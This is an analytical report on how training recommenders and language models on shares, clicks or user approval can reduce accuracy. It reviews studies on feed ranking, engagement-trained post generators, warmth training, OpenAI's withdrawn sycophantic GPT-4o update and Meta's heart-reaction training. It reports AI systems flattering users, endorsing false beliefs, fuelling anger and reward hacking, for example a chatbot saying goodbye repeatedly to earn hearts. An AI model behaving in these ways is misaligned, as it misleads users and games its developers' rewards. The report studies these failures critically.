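| Considered rating | An answer to a direct question about accuracy | Directly, though the person may be mistaken |

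Averaging makes considered ratings much more reliable. Pennycook and Rand report that the average rating from even a small group of ordinary people can agree with professional fact-checkers as well as the fact-checkers agree with one another, but in some of their experiments individuals rated only about 60 per cent of the true headlines accurate. Ratings are also much harder to collect than clicks or shares. When the bots on Twitter asked users to judge a single headline, very few replied.

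## What happens when a system is trained on engagement

Clicks, shares and likes are only loosely related to accuracy, and studies disagree about whether false stories get more of them. A preference of a few per cent hardly matters when one person decides whether to share one story, but it can matter much more in a system trained to increase engagement, because training can compound it many times over.

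### How optimisation enlarges a small preference

Developers often train a language model, a program that writes text, by rewarding the outputs that a reward model scores highly. They usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with, because otherwise it may learn to write nonsense that happens to score well. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model produces output y, π(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. Training then looks for the probabilities that maximise

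Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Vosoughi and colleagues used to compare the topics of tweets and which here measures drift. β sets the penalty for drift, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation.

At the maximum, a small change in any π(y) makes no difference. Differentiating, with a constant λ to keep the probabilities adding up to one, gives

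r(y) − β ln[π(y) / π₀(y)] − β − λ = 0

and solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as new evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same formula and points out that it holds whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check for correct answers. Truth affects the outcome only if it affects the reward.

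If the reward r is the logarithm of an output's expected number of shares, s, then exp(r/β) equals s^(1/β). At β = 1 the trained model weights outputs in proportion to their expected shares, at β = 0.25 in proportion to the fourth power, and at β = 0.1 in proportion to the tenth power.

Suppose that 10 per cent of the starting model's outputs are false, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that false items get 1.7 times as many shares as true ones. At β = 0.25, the odds rise by a factor of 1.7⁴, or 8.35, from 0.11 to 0.93. The share of outputs that are false is then 0.93/1.93, or 48 per cent.

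| Shares of a false item, relative to a true one | False fraction at β = 1 | At β = 0.25 | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 16% | 48% | 96% |
| 1.07 | 11% | 13% | 18% |
| 0.63 | 7% | 2% | 0.1% |

The 1.7 is the odds ratio for a repost in the 2018 Twitter study, used here as if it were a ratio of shares. The 1.07 comes from comparing low- and high-quality news sites within the same user's posts, and the 0.63 from the tweets that Birdwatch volunteers checked. Stronger optimisation produces more falsehood in the top two rows and almost eliminates it in the bottom one. Anyone who predicts that training on engagement will fill a system's output with falsehood therefore has to show that false items earn more engagement in the data the system learns from.

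### What the calculation assumes

The table assumes that the reward model predicts shares correctly, that training reaches the best possible probabilities, and that the ratio stays the same however many false items the model writes. But readers might tire of a style or stop trusting its source. Upworthy's visitors, for instance, clicked less over the years.

The effect of a given β also depends on the scale of the reward. If developers used the number of shares itself as the reward, and a false item got 17 shares and a true one 10, then at β = 1 the odds would be multiplied by e⁷, or about 1,100. The false fraction would be 99 per cent instead of 16.

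Another assumption is that all false items earn one reward and all true items earn another. When rewards vary within each group, the result of strong optimisation depends more on the best performers than on the averages. Suppose every false item gets 2.5 shares, while half of the true items get 1 and half get 3. False items get more shares on average, and at β = 1 their fraction rises from 10 to 12 per cent. But at β = 0.1 it falls to about 3.5 per cent, because the model concentrates on the true items that get 3. In the 2018 data the most successful stories were false, which would push the result the other way. But only differences that the reward model can predict would count, and much of the difference between an enormous cascade and the rest may be luck.

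Finally, false items might be shared more for reasons other than their falsehood. True political stories in the 2018 data were more likely to be reposted than false stories on other subjects. A model trained on those reposts could raise its reward by writing more about politics without writing anything false.

### Choosing posts and writing them

A recommender, the software that decides which posts appear in a feed, can only choose among posts that already exist. It usually sorts them by predicted engagement and shows the top few, which resembles using the formula above with a very small β. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that X's system gathers about 1,500 candidates each time someone opens the "For You" feed. If 1 per cent of them are false, the recommender has about 15 false posts to choose from, enough to fill the first screen but not a long session.

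A text generator has no such limit, since it can write a false version of any true story. The formula only multiplies the starting probabilities, so training can't produce an output that started with zero probability. But a language model gives some probability to almost any sentence, including an accurate report with one figure changed.

A recommender can also increase the number of false posts if people learn to write what it promotes. This takes time and depends on many people's decisions, whereas a generator's output changes as soon as its developers release a new version.

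### What an engagement-based feed promotes

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared two feeds for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without having seen the feed first.

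The table gives the difference between the engagement-based feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations of the ratings.

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| How the reader felt about the other side afterwards | −0.17 |
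| Whether the reader wanted such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Whether the reader wanted such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would make the average tweet in the engagement-based feed angrier than about 68 per cent of tweets in the chronological one. People slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall but liked its political tweets less than the chronological feed's, even though Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

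Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of about 20, that each person said they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based feed, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents were about as common in both feeds. Ranking by what people say they want may therefore make feeds calmer without making them fairer, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would make them more accurate.

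None of these ratings concerned truth. Anger connects them to false news, because McLoughlin and colleagues found that links to unreliable sites provoke outrage more often than links to trustworthy sites do. That connection may be weak. Suppose again that 20 per cent of links to trustworthy sites and 32 per cent of links to unreliable ones provoke outrage. A feed that showed outrage-provoking posts twice as often as others would show the unreliable links only 10 per cent more often than the trustworthy ones, on average (1.32 divided by 1.20).

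The algorithm also adds tweets from accounts the user doesn't follow, so some of the extra anger may come from those accounts rather than from the ranking. The experiment captured only one moment, so the measured gap leaves out any influence the algorithm had already had on what people write.

A larger audit of X found a similar pattern after the 2024 American election. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts for 24 days. A language model controlled each account, playing one of 14 characters based on census and political survey data. The model read each post and decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Across more than 200,000 views, the algorithmic feed contained more toxic, polarising, political and right-leaning posts than the chronological one.

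These categories did not include accuracy either. The feed also responded to which posts the accounts liked, and a language model may not like the same posts as the person it imitates, so real users with the same politics might have received a different feed.

### Facebook's reaction weights

Facebook's researchers connected an engagement signal with misinformation. In the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, Merril and Oremus (2021) reported from internal documents that, from 2017, Facebook's ranking algorithm counted an emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry", as five likes. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that all five new reactions had the same weight, although the headline suggests a special bonus for anger.

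Giving angry reactions the same weight as other emoji reactions could still favour posts that made people angry. At one point per like and five per angry reaction, a post with 200 likes and 10 angry reactions would have scored 250, while one with 60 likes and 60 angry reactions would have scored 360. If angry reactions counted for nothing, the scores would be 200 and 60.

According to Nieman Lab (2021), a Facebook employee had warned that the weights could promote spam and clickbait, and in 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked documents, dates the finding to 2018. It also reports that reducing the angry reaction's weight limited the spread of such content, and that Facebook later set the weight to zero.

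This is unusually direct evidence, because Facebook changed the signal on a real platform and low-quality content then decreased. But the published accounts don't give the size of the reduction, and they combine misinformation with toxicity and other low-quality material. They also cover only one reaction. McLoughlin and colleagues linked unreliable sites most strongly to Anger, so removing the weight from that reaction alone may have helped more than removing it from all five.

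### Low-credibility posts in the feed

Several audits have measured low-credibility content directly, using labels for each source. For *Evaluating Twitter's algorithmic amplification of low-credibility content*, Corsi (2024) collected about 2.7 million tweets on COVID-19 and climate change from 14 days in January 2023. He compared views of tweets linking to low- and high-credibility sites, among tweets with similar engagement from accounts with similar follower counts. Li and Gao cite the study as one of those that found low-credibility content was amplified.

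If two tweets have the same engagement but one has more views, the one with more views drew fewer reactions per view. So when low-credibility tweets get more views than other tweets with the same engagement, the reason can't simply be that readers found them more engaging. The extra views could come from the algorithm, but also from search or from links on other sites.

The effect also varies between users. During the 2022 American midterm elections, Twitter's algorithmic feed changed how much low-quality information and how many election rumours automated test accounts saw. The change depended on the politics of the accounts that the test accounts followed.

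On other platforms, the evidence is about popularity rather than ranking. Science Feedback's *An unfair (algorithmic?) advantage* covered 195 accounts on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram from January to mid-June 2024, before the European Parliament elections. Posts from low-credibility accounts got significantly more engagement or views than those from high-credibility accounts with similar numbers of followers. This doesn't show that algorithms favored those posts, because more enthusiastic followers could produce the same result.

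Li and Gao tried to separate the algorithm's contribution by rebuilding it. X published much of its ranking code in 2023. The system predicts the probability p of each kind of engagement, multiplies it by a weight w and adds up the results:

S = Σ w p

A reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. In August 2026 X published new weights, in which a reply counts for 5.0. Changes like this can reverse the order of two posts:

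| | Chance of a like | Of a repost | Of a reply | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post that attracts quick reactions | 20% | 4% | 0.5% | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Post that attracts discussion | 5% | 1% | 1.5% | 0.24 | 0.11 |

(The probabilities are invented, and the last column assumes that the weights of likes and reposts stayed the same.)

Li and Gao argue that adding up the predictions helps low-credibility posts, because many quick reactions can make up for a lack of replies. In their collection of tweets about the 2024 American election, replies made up 33.0 per cent of engagement with low-credibility tweets and 46.4 per cent of engagement with high-credibility tweets that had the same total engagement. In their simulations of how posts spread, changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of low-credibility posts and sometimes increased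 it. A rule that lowered a post's score unless the system expected enough replies and quotes reduced the advantage without reducing total engagement.

The simulation is useful because nobody outside X can run such an experiment on the platform. But its users were simulated too, and real people would change what they post if the rule changed. Li and Gao also treat replies as a sign of careful thought, but many aren't. An insult takes a few seconds to type, and a false claim can attract hundreds of corrections. A rule that requires replies might reward whoever starts the most arguments. The study doesn't show that low-credibility posts get more engagement overall, and Li and Gao say that such posts don't necessarily get more.

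### Models trained to win simulated audiences

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), the best-known test with text generators, El and Zou trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write social media posts about news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They instructed the models to get as many likes as possible while staying faithful to the facts.

For each of 1,024 articles, the model wrote two posts. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, then simulated 20 people and chose which post each of them would like. El and Zou kept the post the majority preferred and trained the first model to imitate it. In a variation, they also trained it to predict the comments the simulated people made about the two posts. They tested the trained models on 1,024 new articles.

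The trained models became more popular. In the strongest result, posts from the trained Qwen model won 57.5 per cent of comparisons with posts from the untrained version. The paper's summary reports this as a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement, alongside 188.6 per cent more disinformation.

That second figure is a rise from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of posts, or from about 17 posts to 49. El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, which gave eight results in all, and this rise is the largest. They described the first audience with short biographies and the second only by age, sex, education, income and whether its members lived in a city.

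| Model and audience | Posts with disinformation before training | Trained on winning posts | Trained on winning posts and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, biographies | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Llama, biographies | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Qwen, demographic details | 2.70% | 2.38% | 4.79% |
| Llama, demographic details | 5.86% | 4.39% | 5.66% |

All eight trained models got more likes, but disinformation increased in only three and fell in the other five. El and Zou report an average increase in disinformation of 71 per cent for the audience with biographies, but that average gives the large percentage changes in Qwen's low rate as much weight as the smaller ones in Llama's high rate. The average share of posts with disinformation rose only from 4.7 to 5.2 per cent for that audience and stayed at 4.3 per cent for the other.

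El and Zou counted a post as disinformation if GPT-4o judged that it contained numbers that were not in the article. In one case, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. This test would also flag a correct number from another source and miss an invented quotation. Human checkers agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 posts, but 20 posts are too few to estimate reliably how many errors it made on the other thousand.

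Selecting the winning posts can't easily explain the whole increase either. If 1.66 per cent of posts contain an invented number and the audience always prefers those posts, keeping the preferred post from each pair raises their share to at most 3.3 per cent. After training, Qwen's rates were 3.97 and 4.79 per cent. The first could exceed the limit by chance, but the second suggests that training also changed Qwen in another way, perhaps by making it use more numbers of every kind. A model trained on randomly chosen posts would have helped separate the two effects, but El and Zou did not include one.

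The effect on style was more consistent than the effect on accuracy. When the same models were trained to win votes from a simulated audience, their campaign speeches became more populist in all eight comparisons. Training them to win likes did not reliably make their posts less accurate.

### Whether simulated audiences behave like people

El and Zou's simulated readers saw the two posts but not the article, so they could not tell that a death toll was wrong. Some of the characters they played were fictional, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou acknowledge that real people may know more about a subject and punish invented facts.

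They did test one model with real people, but only on selling products. Participants preferred the trained model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 choices, or 56 per cent, almost exactly the advantage the simulation had predicted. This is encouraging for simulations of shopping, but it doesn't show how people would react to a false news post. The 925 choices also came from only 38 people and 49 products, so they were not independent.

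Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, found that models are often poor at predicting what people click. They used Upworthy's headline tests and asked models which of two headlines for the same article had got more clicks. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Small model (Qwen), asked which headline it would click | 53.7% |
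| Large commercial model (Claude Opus 5.5), asked which got more clicks | 72.1% |
| The same small model, trained on real clicks | 86.5% |

When prompted, the small model favored headlines with a question mark, although real readers clicked on them less. A writer trained on its preferences would learn to phrase headlines as questions and could lose readers. El and Zou used a different model as their audience, but its likes may differ just as much from real people's.

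Developers can also build a fairly accurate reward model from click records, as the 86.5 per cent figure shows. That figure is optimistic because Jung and An used only pairs with a clear difference in clicks. Their method worked less well on other tasks. For news clicks, a commercial model given the reader's earlier clicks did as well as the trained one, and no model did much better than chance at predicting how long people would watch a video. Jung and An didn't test what happens when a text generator is trained with such a model as its reward.

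### Generators trained on real clicks

Meta has already used real clicks to train a generator of advertising text. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe AdLlama, which suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. They trained a reward model on clicks from pairs of past advertisements that differed only in their wording, and then trained AdLlama to score higher on that model. They also penalized drift, as described above, and length.

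In this kind of reward model, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that one text beats the other. If a misleading version of an advertisement beats an honest one 60 per cent of the time, the odds are 1.5. Training at β = 0.25 would multiply the model's odds of producing the misleading version rather than the honest one by 1.5⁴, or about 5.

Meta tested AdLlama for ten weeks in 2024 with 34,849 advertisers, who received either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good advertisements. AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7 per cent, from about 3.1 to 3.3 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this increase runs from roughly 1 to 13 per cent. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 per cent more versions of their text.

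The experiment shows that training on clicks works with real people, but the results cover only clicks, views and the number of advertisements. Jiang and colleagues suggest creativity, tone and variety as further goals for the model, and don't mention accuracy. Advertisers had to approve each text before anyone saw it, which may have prevented some false claims, but someone who runs thousands of automated accounts might not check anything.

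Other research on generators has the same gap. *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (2025) trained one model on randomly chosen YouTube comments and another on the most liked ones. The study predicted about three times as many likes for the second model's comments (7.25 versus 2.20), but no real users saw them. It based the predictions on similarity to other comments, so a model trained to imitate popular comments was almost bound to do well.

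Developers could instead reward engagement and penalise what they don't want. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) tries this for headlines, using a second model to score how much each one resembles clickbait. The scorer separated clickbait from neutral headlines almost perfectly, but the researchers generated the test clickbait with the same set of tricks as the training clickbait. A plain headline can also be false, so a similar system for false news would need a model that detects falsehood.

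Such a detector would have to be very good. In the earlier example, 10 per cent of outputs are false and get 1.7 times as many shares as true ones. If a detector blocks 80 per cent of the false outputs and none of the true ones, about 2 per cent of the remaining outputs are false before any training on shares. Training at β = 0.25 raises this to 16 per cent, which is more than the original 10 per cent, and training at β = 0.1 raises it to 82 per cent. Nearly all of these false outputs are ones the detector can't recognise.

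## What happens when a system is trained on users' and raters' approval

Developers of chat assistants usually rely on approval rather than clicks or shares. They take a language model that has learned to predict text and train it to imitate good answers. People then compare or rate further answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the developers train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If two answers score 2 and 1, a typical reward model predicts that raters will prefer the higher-scoring one 73 per cent of the time (1/(1 + e⁻¹)). The formula from the previous section gives the effect of this training, with approval in place of shares.

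Approval is rarely the only reward used in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company also considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and that the weight given to each reward shapes how the assistant behaves.

### How rating an answer differs from sharing a story

Some of the reasons people share false news don't apply to raters, who have no followers to impress or political allies to please. Paid raters are also asked about quality, which should make them think about accuracy more than a share button does. Users who rate an assistant's answers usually asked the question themselves and want an answer they can use. But they often asked because they didn't know the answer, which makes it hard for them to notice a mistake. Paid raters judge answers to other people's questions and have little reason to look up a claim unless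 the task requires it.

Raters may not read the whole answer. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, asked 300 people to choose the more helpful of two answers. The researchers blurred the text except where the rater pointed the mouse, so they could record what each person read. Raters reread something in 54 per cent of trials but tended to skip the later parts of answers. A false claim near the end of a long answer could therefore escape notice. The researchers excluded the longest tenth of the items, so raters may skip more in ordinary work.

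In one example, someone asked for interesting flavourings for beef patties. The answer the rater chose included the claim that mayonnaise is used as a weapon, and the rater lingered on those words. This might reflect an attraction to novelty, but it is a single case, and the rater may have been puzzled rather than impressed.

People who check an AI system's work may also let errors pass to save effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), reviewers of AI-generated labels showed a weak tendency to report too few errors, and extra pay for the best performers made no meaningful difference. Raters choose between answers instead of correcting labels, but they have the same incentive to finish quickly.

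### Whether a cheerful tone wins votes

On the website LMArena, visitors ask two unnamed AI models a question and vote for the better answer. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify the tone of the answers and calculated how often each tone won.

| Tone of the answer | Wins against a neutral answer |
|---|---|
| Very positive | 64% |
| Positive | 59% |
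| Very negative | 54% |
| Negative | 36% |

Very negative answers probably did well because some users asked to be insulted, with requests such as "Roast me". Otherwise, voters preferred cheerful answers.

These percentages exaggerate the effect of tone, because the models that write cheerfully may also write longer or better answers. The researchers therefore fitted a logistic regression that separated tone from each model's overall quality and from the length and formatting of its answers. The coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one, a gap of 0.054. Without length and formatting in the regression, the gap was 0.088, so nearly 40 per cent of it reflected the length and formatting of cheerful answers. Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238. The number of emoji made almost no difference (−0.004).

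If the regression treats each tone as a yes-or-no variable, a gap of 0.054 means that a very positive answer beats an otherwise similar neutral one only about 51 per cent of the time. Strong optimisation could still amplify this preference. At β = 0.1, an assistant that began by writing equal numbers of both would end up writing very positive answers 63 per cent of the time.

Chen, Chiang and colleagues note that their analysis is observational and that positive answers may be better in ways they did not measure. They also did not test whether the winning answers were true.

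### What warmth does to accuracy

A preference for cheerful answers matters more if tone affects accuracy as well as style. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026; first version 2025) tested whether it does in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style without changing its content. They then trained five language models to imitate the warmer replies.

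The original models gave wrong answers 4 to 35 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the test. Training for warmth increased errors on all four tests:

| Test | Increase in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical questions | 8.6 |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

The average increase was 7.4 percentage points. The range in the abstract, 10 to 30 points, is higher than the average for any of the tests, so it can describe only particular models or conditions.

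Warm models did worse still when the user expressed sadness along with a question, and the gap between them and the original models grew to 11.9 points. The gap was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Agreeing with a user's false belief is a form of sycophancy.

The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals', so further training did not by itself cause the warm models' extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on the knowledge test. The warm models' answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in their error rates only to 7.0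 points.

Ibrahim and colleagues compared only 50 of GPT-4o's warmer rewrites with the original replies. If GPT-4o dropped qualifications or softened corrections in some of the others, the models could have learned to be less careful from those changes rather than from warmth itself. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may lose less accuracy.

No one rated answers during this training, so the experiment shows that making a model warmer can reduce its accuracy, but not how much warmer a model would become if it were trained on approval. If voters only slightly prefer a cheerful tone, and developers also reward correct answers, accuracy could fall by much less than 7 points.

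### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says thumbs data is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

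This is the clearest public case of approval training going wrong in a widely used product, but it does not show how much of the damage the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data caused. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how it used memory and recent data. It called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison of versions with and without the new reward.

OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and it trusted the users over the testers. But it had judged the user trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same signal it had added to training. If a model learns to win approval by agreeing with people, that change will look like an improvement on a test that measures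 approval.

### Meta's training on "love" reactions

Meta measured the effect of an approval signal more directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether users of Meta's chatbot would respond to an answer with a heart ("love") reaction. They chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot one to two weeks later.

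Users gave hearts to only about one answer in a thousand. The researchers therefore built a training set of a million examples in which one in ten had a heart. They combined the resulting reward with existing ones for helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions of the chatbot on at least a million prompts each:

| | No love reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
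| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent increase means about 1,280 hearts per million answers instead of 1,000. Its 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 19 to 37 per cent, and the interval for the smaller increase is 1 to 19 per cent. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because one person may have sent many of the prompts.

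Training made the chatbot more cheerful and fonder of exclamation marks. The largest increases in hearts came in role-playing, relationship support and casual conversation.

The chatbot also learned to say goodbye too often. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply, even when the user had not finished. This is reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what its developers wanted.

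The farewells probably account for little of the overall gain. If an answer with "bye" attracts twice as many hearts as average, raising the share of such answers from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent would increase total hearts by only about 2 per cent. The more cheerful tone is a more likely source of the rest.

Han and colleagues found that users also gave hearts to factual answers they thought were correct, so hearts carry some information about accuracy. But they did not report how often the chatbot made factual errors in their live test, and a helpfulness score doesn't measure that. The results therefore show that training on hearts makes a chatbot more cheerful, but they don't show whether training on hearts makes the chatbot less truthful.

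### Pleasant emotions instead of outrage

In these studies, approval mostly rewards pleasant emotions, whereas the emotion most clearly linked to the sharing of unreliable news is outrage. A plausible reason is that outrage in a news story is usually directed at someone else, while an assistant speaks directly to the person who will rate it, and few people approve of an answer that attacks them. The risk to accuracy also differs, because a false news story can win shares by making an opponent look worse than they are, while a false answer can win approval by making the user feel better or confirming what they think.

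An assistant can still take the user's side against someone else, as the withdrawn version of GPT-4o did when it fuelled users' anger. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, describes cases in which Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "abusive" and told the users to leave them. But users gave lower ratings than usual to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted Claude's distorted moral judgements. This suggests that users don't reliably reward an assistant for expressing outrage, even on their behalf.

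### Whether raters prefer novelty

Most of the evidence suggests that raters prefer less novel text, the opposite of the preference that Vosoughi and colleagues proposed to explain the spread of false news. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found that raters prefer typical text, meaning text to which a language model assigns a high probability. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated correctness and helpfulness separately. The answers in each pair had the same prompt and the same correctness rating, and the researchers tested whether the more typical answer was rated more helpful.

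Their model of the reward is

r(y) = u(y) + α ln π₀(y) + ε

where u(y) is the answer's real usefulness, π₀(y) is its probability under a model that has had no approval training, and ε is random error. If α is positive, raters favour typical answers. If it is negative, they favour unusual ones. The researchers estimated α at 0.57 with one language model as the measure of typicality and 0.65 with another, in each case with a margin of 0.07.

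Putting this reward into the formula for training gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(u(y)/β)

so any positive α makes answers that were already likely even more likely. Suppose an assistant has two equally useful jokes about coffee and tells one 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.25, the exponent is 3.28. Training raises the odds from 1.5 to 1.5^3.28, or 3.8, and the assistant then tells the more common joke 79 per cent of the time.

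The same preference would work against surprising falsehoods. If an assistant gives a plain true answer 90 per cent of the time and a surprising false one 10 per cent, and raters think them equally useful, training with the same values would reduce the false answer to less than 0.1 per cent. In the previous section, training on shares at the same β raised false outputs from 10 to 48 per cent. (Both results are only illustrations. Zhang and colleagues measured typicality as an average per word or word fragment, so their α can't predict exact changes in whole answers.)

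But a popular myth may be more typical of text than its correction. If the assistant began by repeating the myth 60 per cent of the time, the same calculation would raise that to 79 per cent. Familiar statements also seem truer to people, as in the experiments on repetition. Approval training may therefore be more likely to favour familiar falsehoods than novel ones.

The estimate of α may also reflect more than raters' preference for familiar answers. Answers with the same correctness rating can differ in clarity, relevance and completeness. If clearer answers are also more typical, α would partly reflect a preference for good writing.

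Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not remove the bias, because a reward model that predicts raters perfectly will also predict their preference for typical text. Skobelev, Fithian and Han make this point in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), but they also show that repetitive output isn't inevitable. They measured how often two answers to the same prompt matched. On survey questions, three of four models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. On programming tasks, some models' answers were more varied than people's and some were less varied. Training on enough human examples brought all four models close to the human level of variety. Because this training used imitation rather than approval, it restores variety without correcting the preference in the ratings.

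People choose novelty in some tasks. In *What Makes an Ideal Quote?* (2026), 100 judges saw short passages, each with two suitable quotations, and picked the one they would use if they were the author. In 78 per cent of comparisons they chose the quotation from a system designed to find novel ones, and in 17 per cent the one from a more conventional system. The quotations may have differed in quality as well as novelty. The preference probably also depends on the task, because a writer who wants a fresh quotation has a reason to value novelty that someone asking about a medicine does not.

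No published study appears to have tested whether raters favour surprising false claims over unsurprising true ones. To separate the effect of surprise from that of falsehood, a study would need four kinds of answer to the same questions: surprising and false, surprising and true, unsurprising and false, and unsurprising and true.

In the closest experiment, reported in *Fool Me, Fool Me* (Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria, 2024), 71 people compared pairs of ChatGPT answers about recent events the model could not know about. ChatGPT admitted this in one answer and confidently gave false information in the other. Although the instructions explained which was which, people preferred the false answer in 69.6 per cent of 355 choices.

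Participants may have preferred an answer that looked complete because no alternative was both true and informative. The result may also depend heavily on who took part. In a later version of the experiment, participants with a bachelor's degree chose the falsehood 76 per cent of the time, while those with only a high-school education or with a postgraduate degree chose it less than 20 per cent of the time. Nothing in the task explains this gap. In written comments, participants also said they trusted ChatGPT more when it admitted ignorance.

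Real conversations suggest that agreement matters more than surprise. *Who's in Charge?* examined 7,200 conversations in which Claude might have distorted a user's view of reality. It did so most often by agreeing with what the user already believed, and rarely by inventing false information. In some severe cases, it confirmed elaborate stories about surveillance and persecution that would have astonished an outsider but not the user, who had proposed them. Users gave higher ratings than usual to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Such cases were very rare, but they resemble the experiments in which people preferred to pass on evidence that fitted their beliefs.

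### Adjusting scores for style

If approval rewards a cheerful tone or a long answer, developers can estimate that effect and subtract it. For two models A and B, the method used at LMArena fits

log odds that A wins = (q_A − q_B) + Σ w(x_A − x_B)

where q is the quality of each model, x is a feature of its answer, such as length or tone, and w is the effect of that feature on votes. The adjusted ranking uses only q.

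LMSYS (2024), the research group behind Chatbot Arena, first adjusted the site's rankings for length and formatting. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. When Chen, Chiang and colleagues also adjusted for tone and emoji in 2025, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 fell, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

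The adjustment can remove quality along with style. A longer answer, for example, may be better because it explains its reasoning. Arena, as the site is now called, acknowledges that its method can't separate quality from style, and proposes randomised trials as a better test. Both adjustments also changed a leaderboard rather than a reward used for training. They could reduce the incentive to write cheerfully, but they would not penalise a false claim made in a neutral tone.

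### Asking about accuracy separately

Developers can also ask raters both whether they like an answer and whether it is correct. HelpSteer already contains both ratings, so a developer could give correctness its own reward instead of relying on general approval. But raters who don't check the facts will still make mistakes, and they may give a typical or well-written falsehood a high correctness rating.

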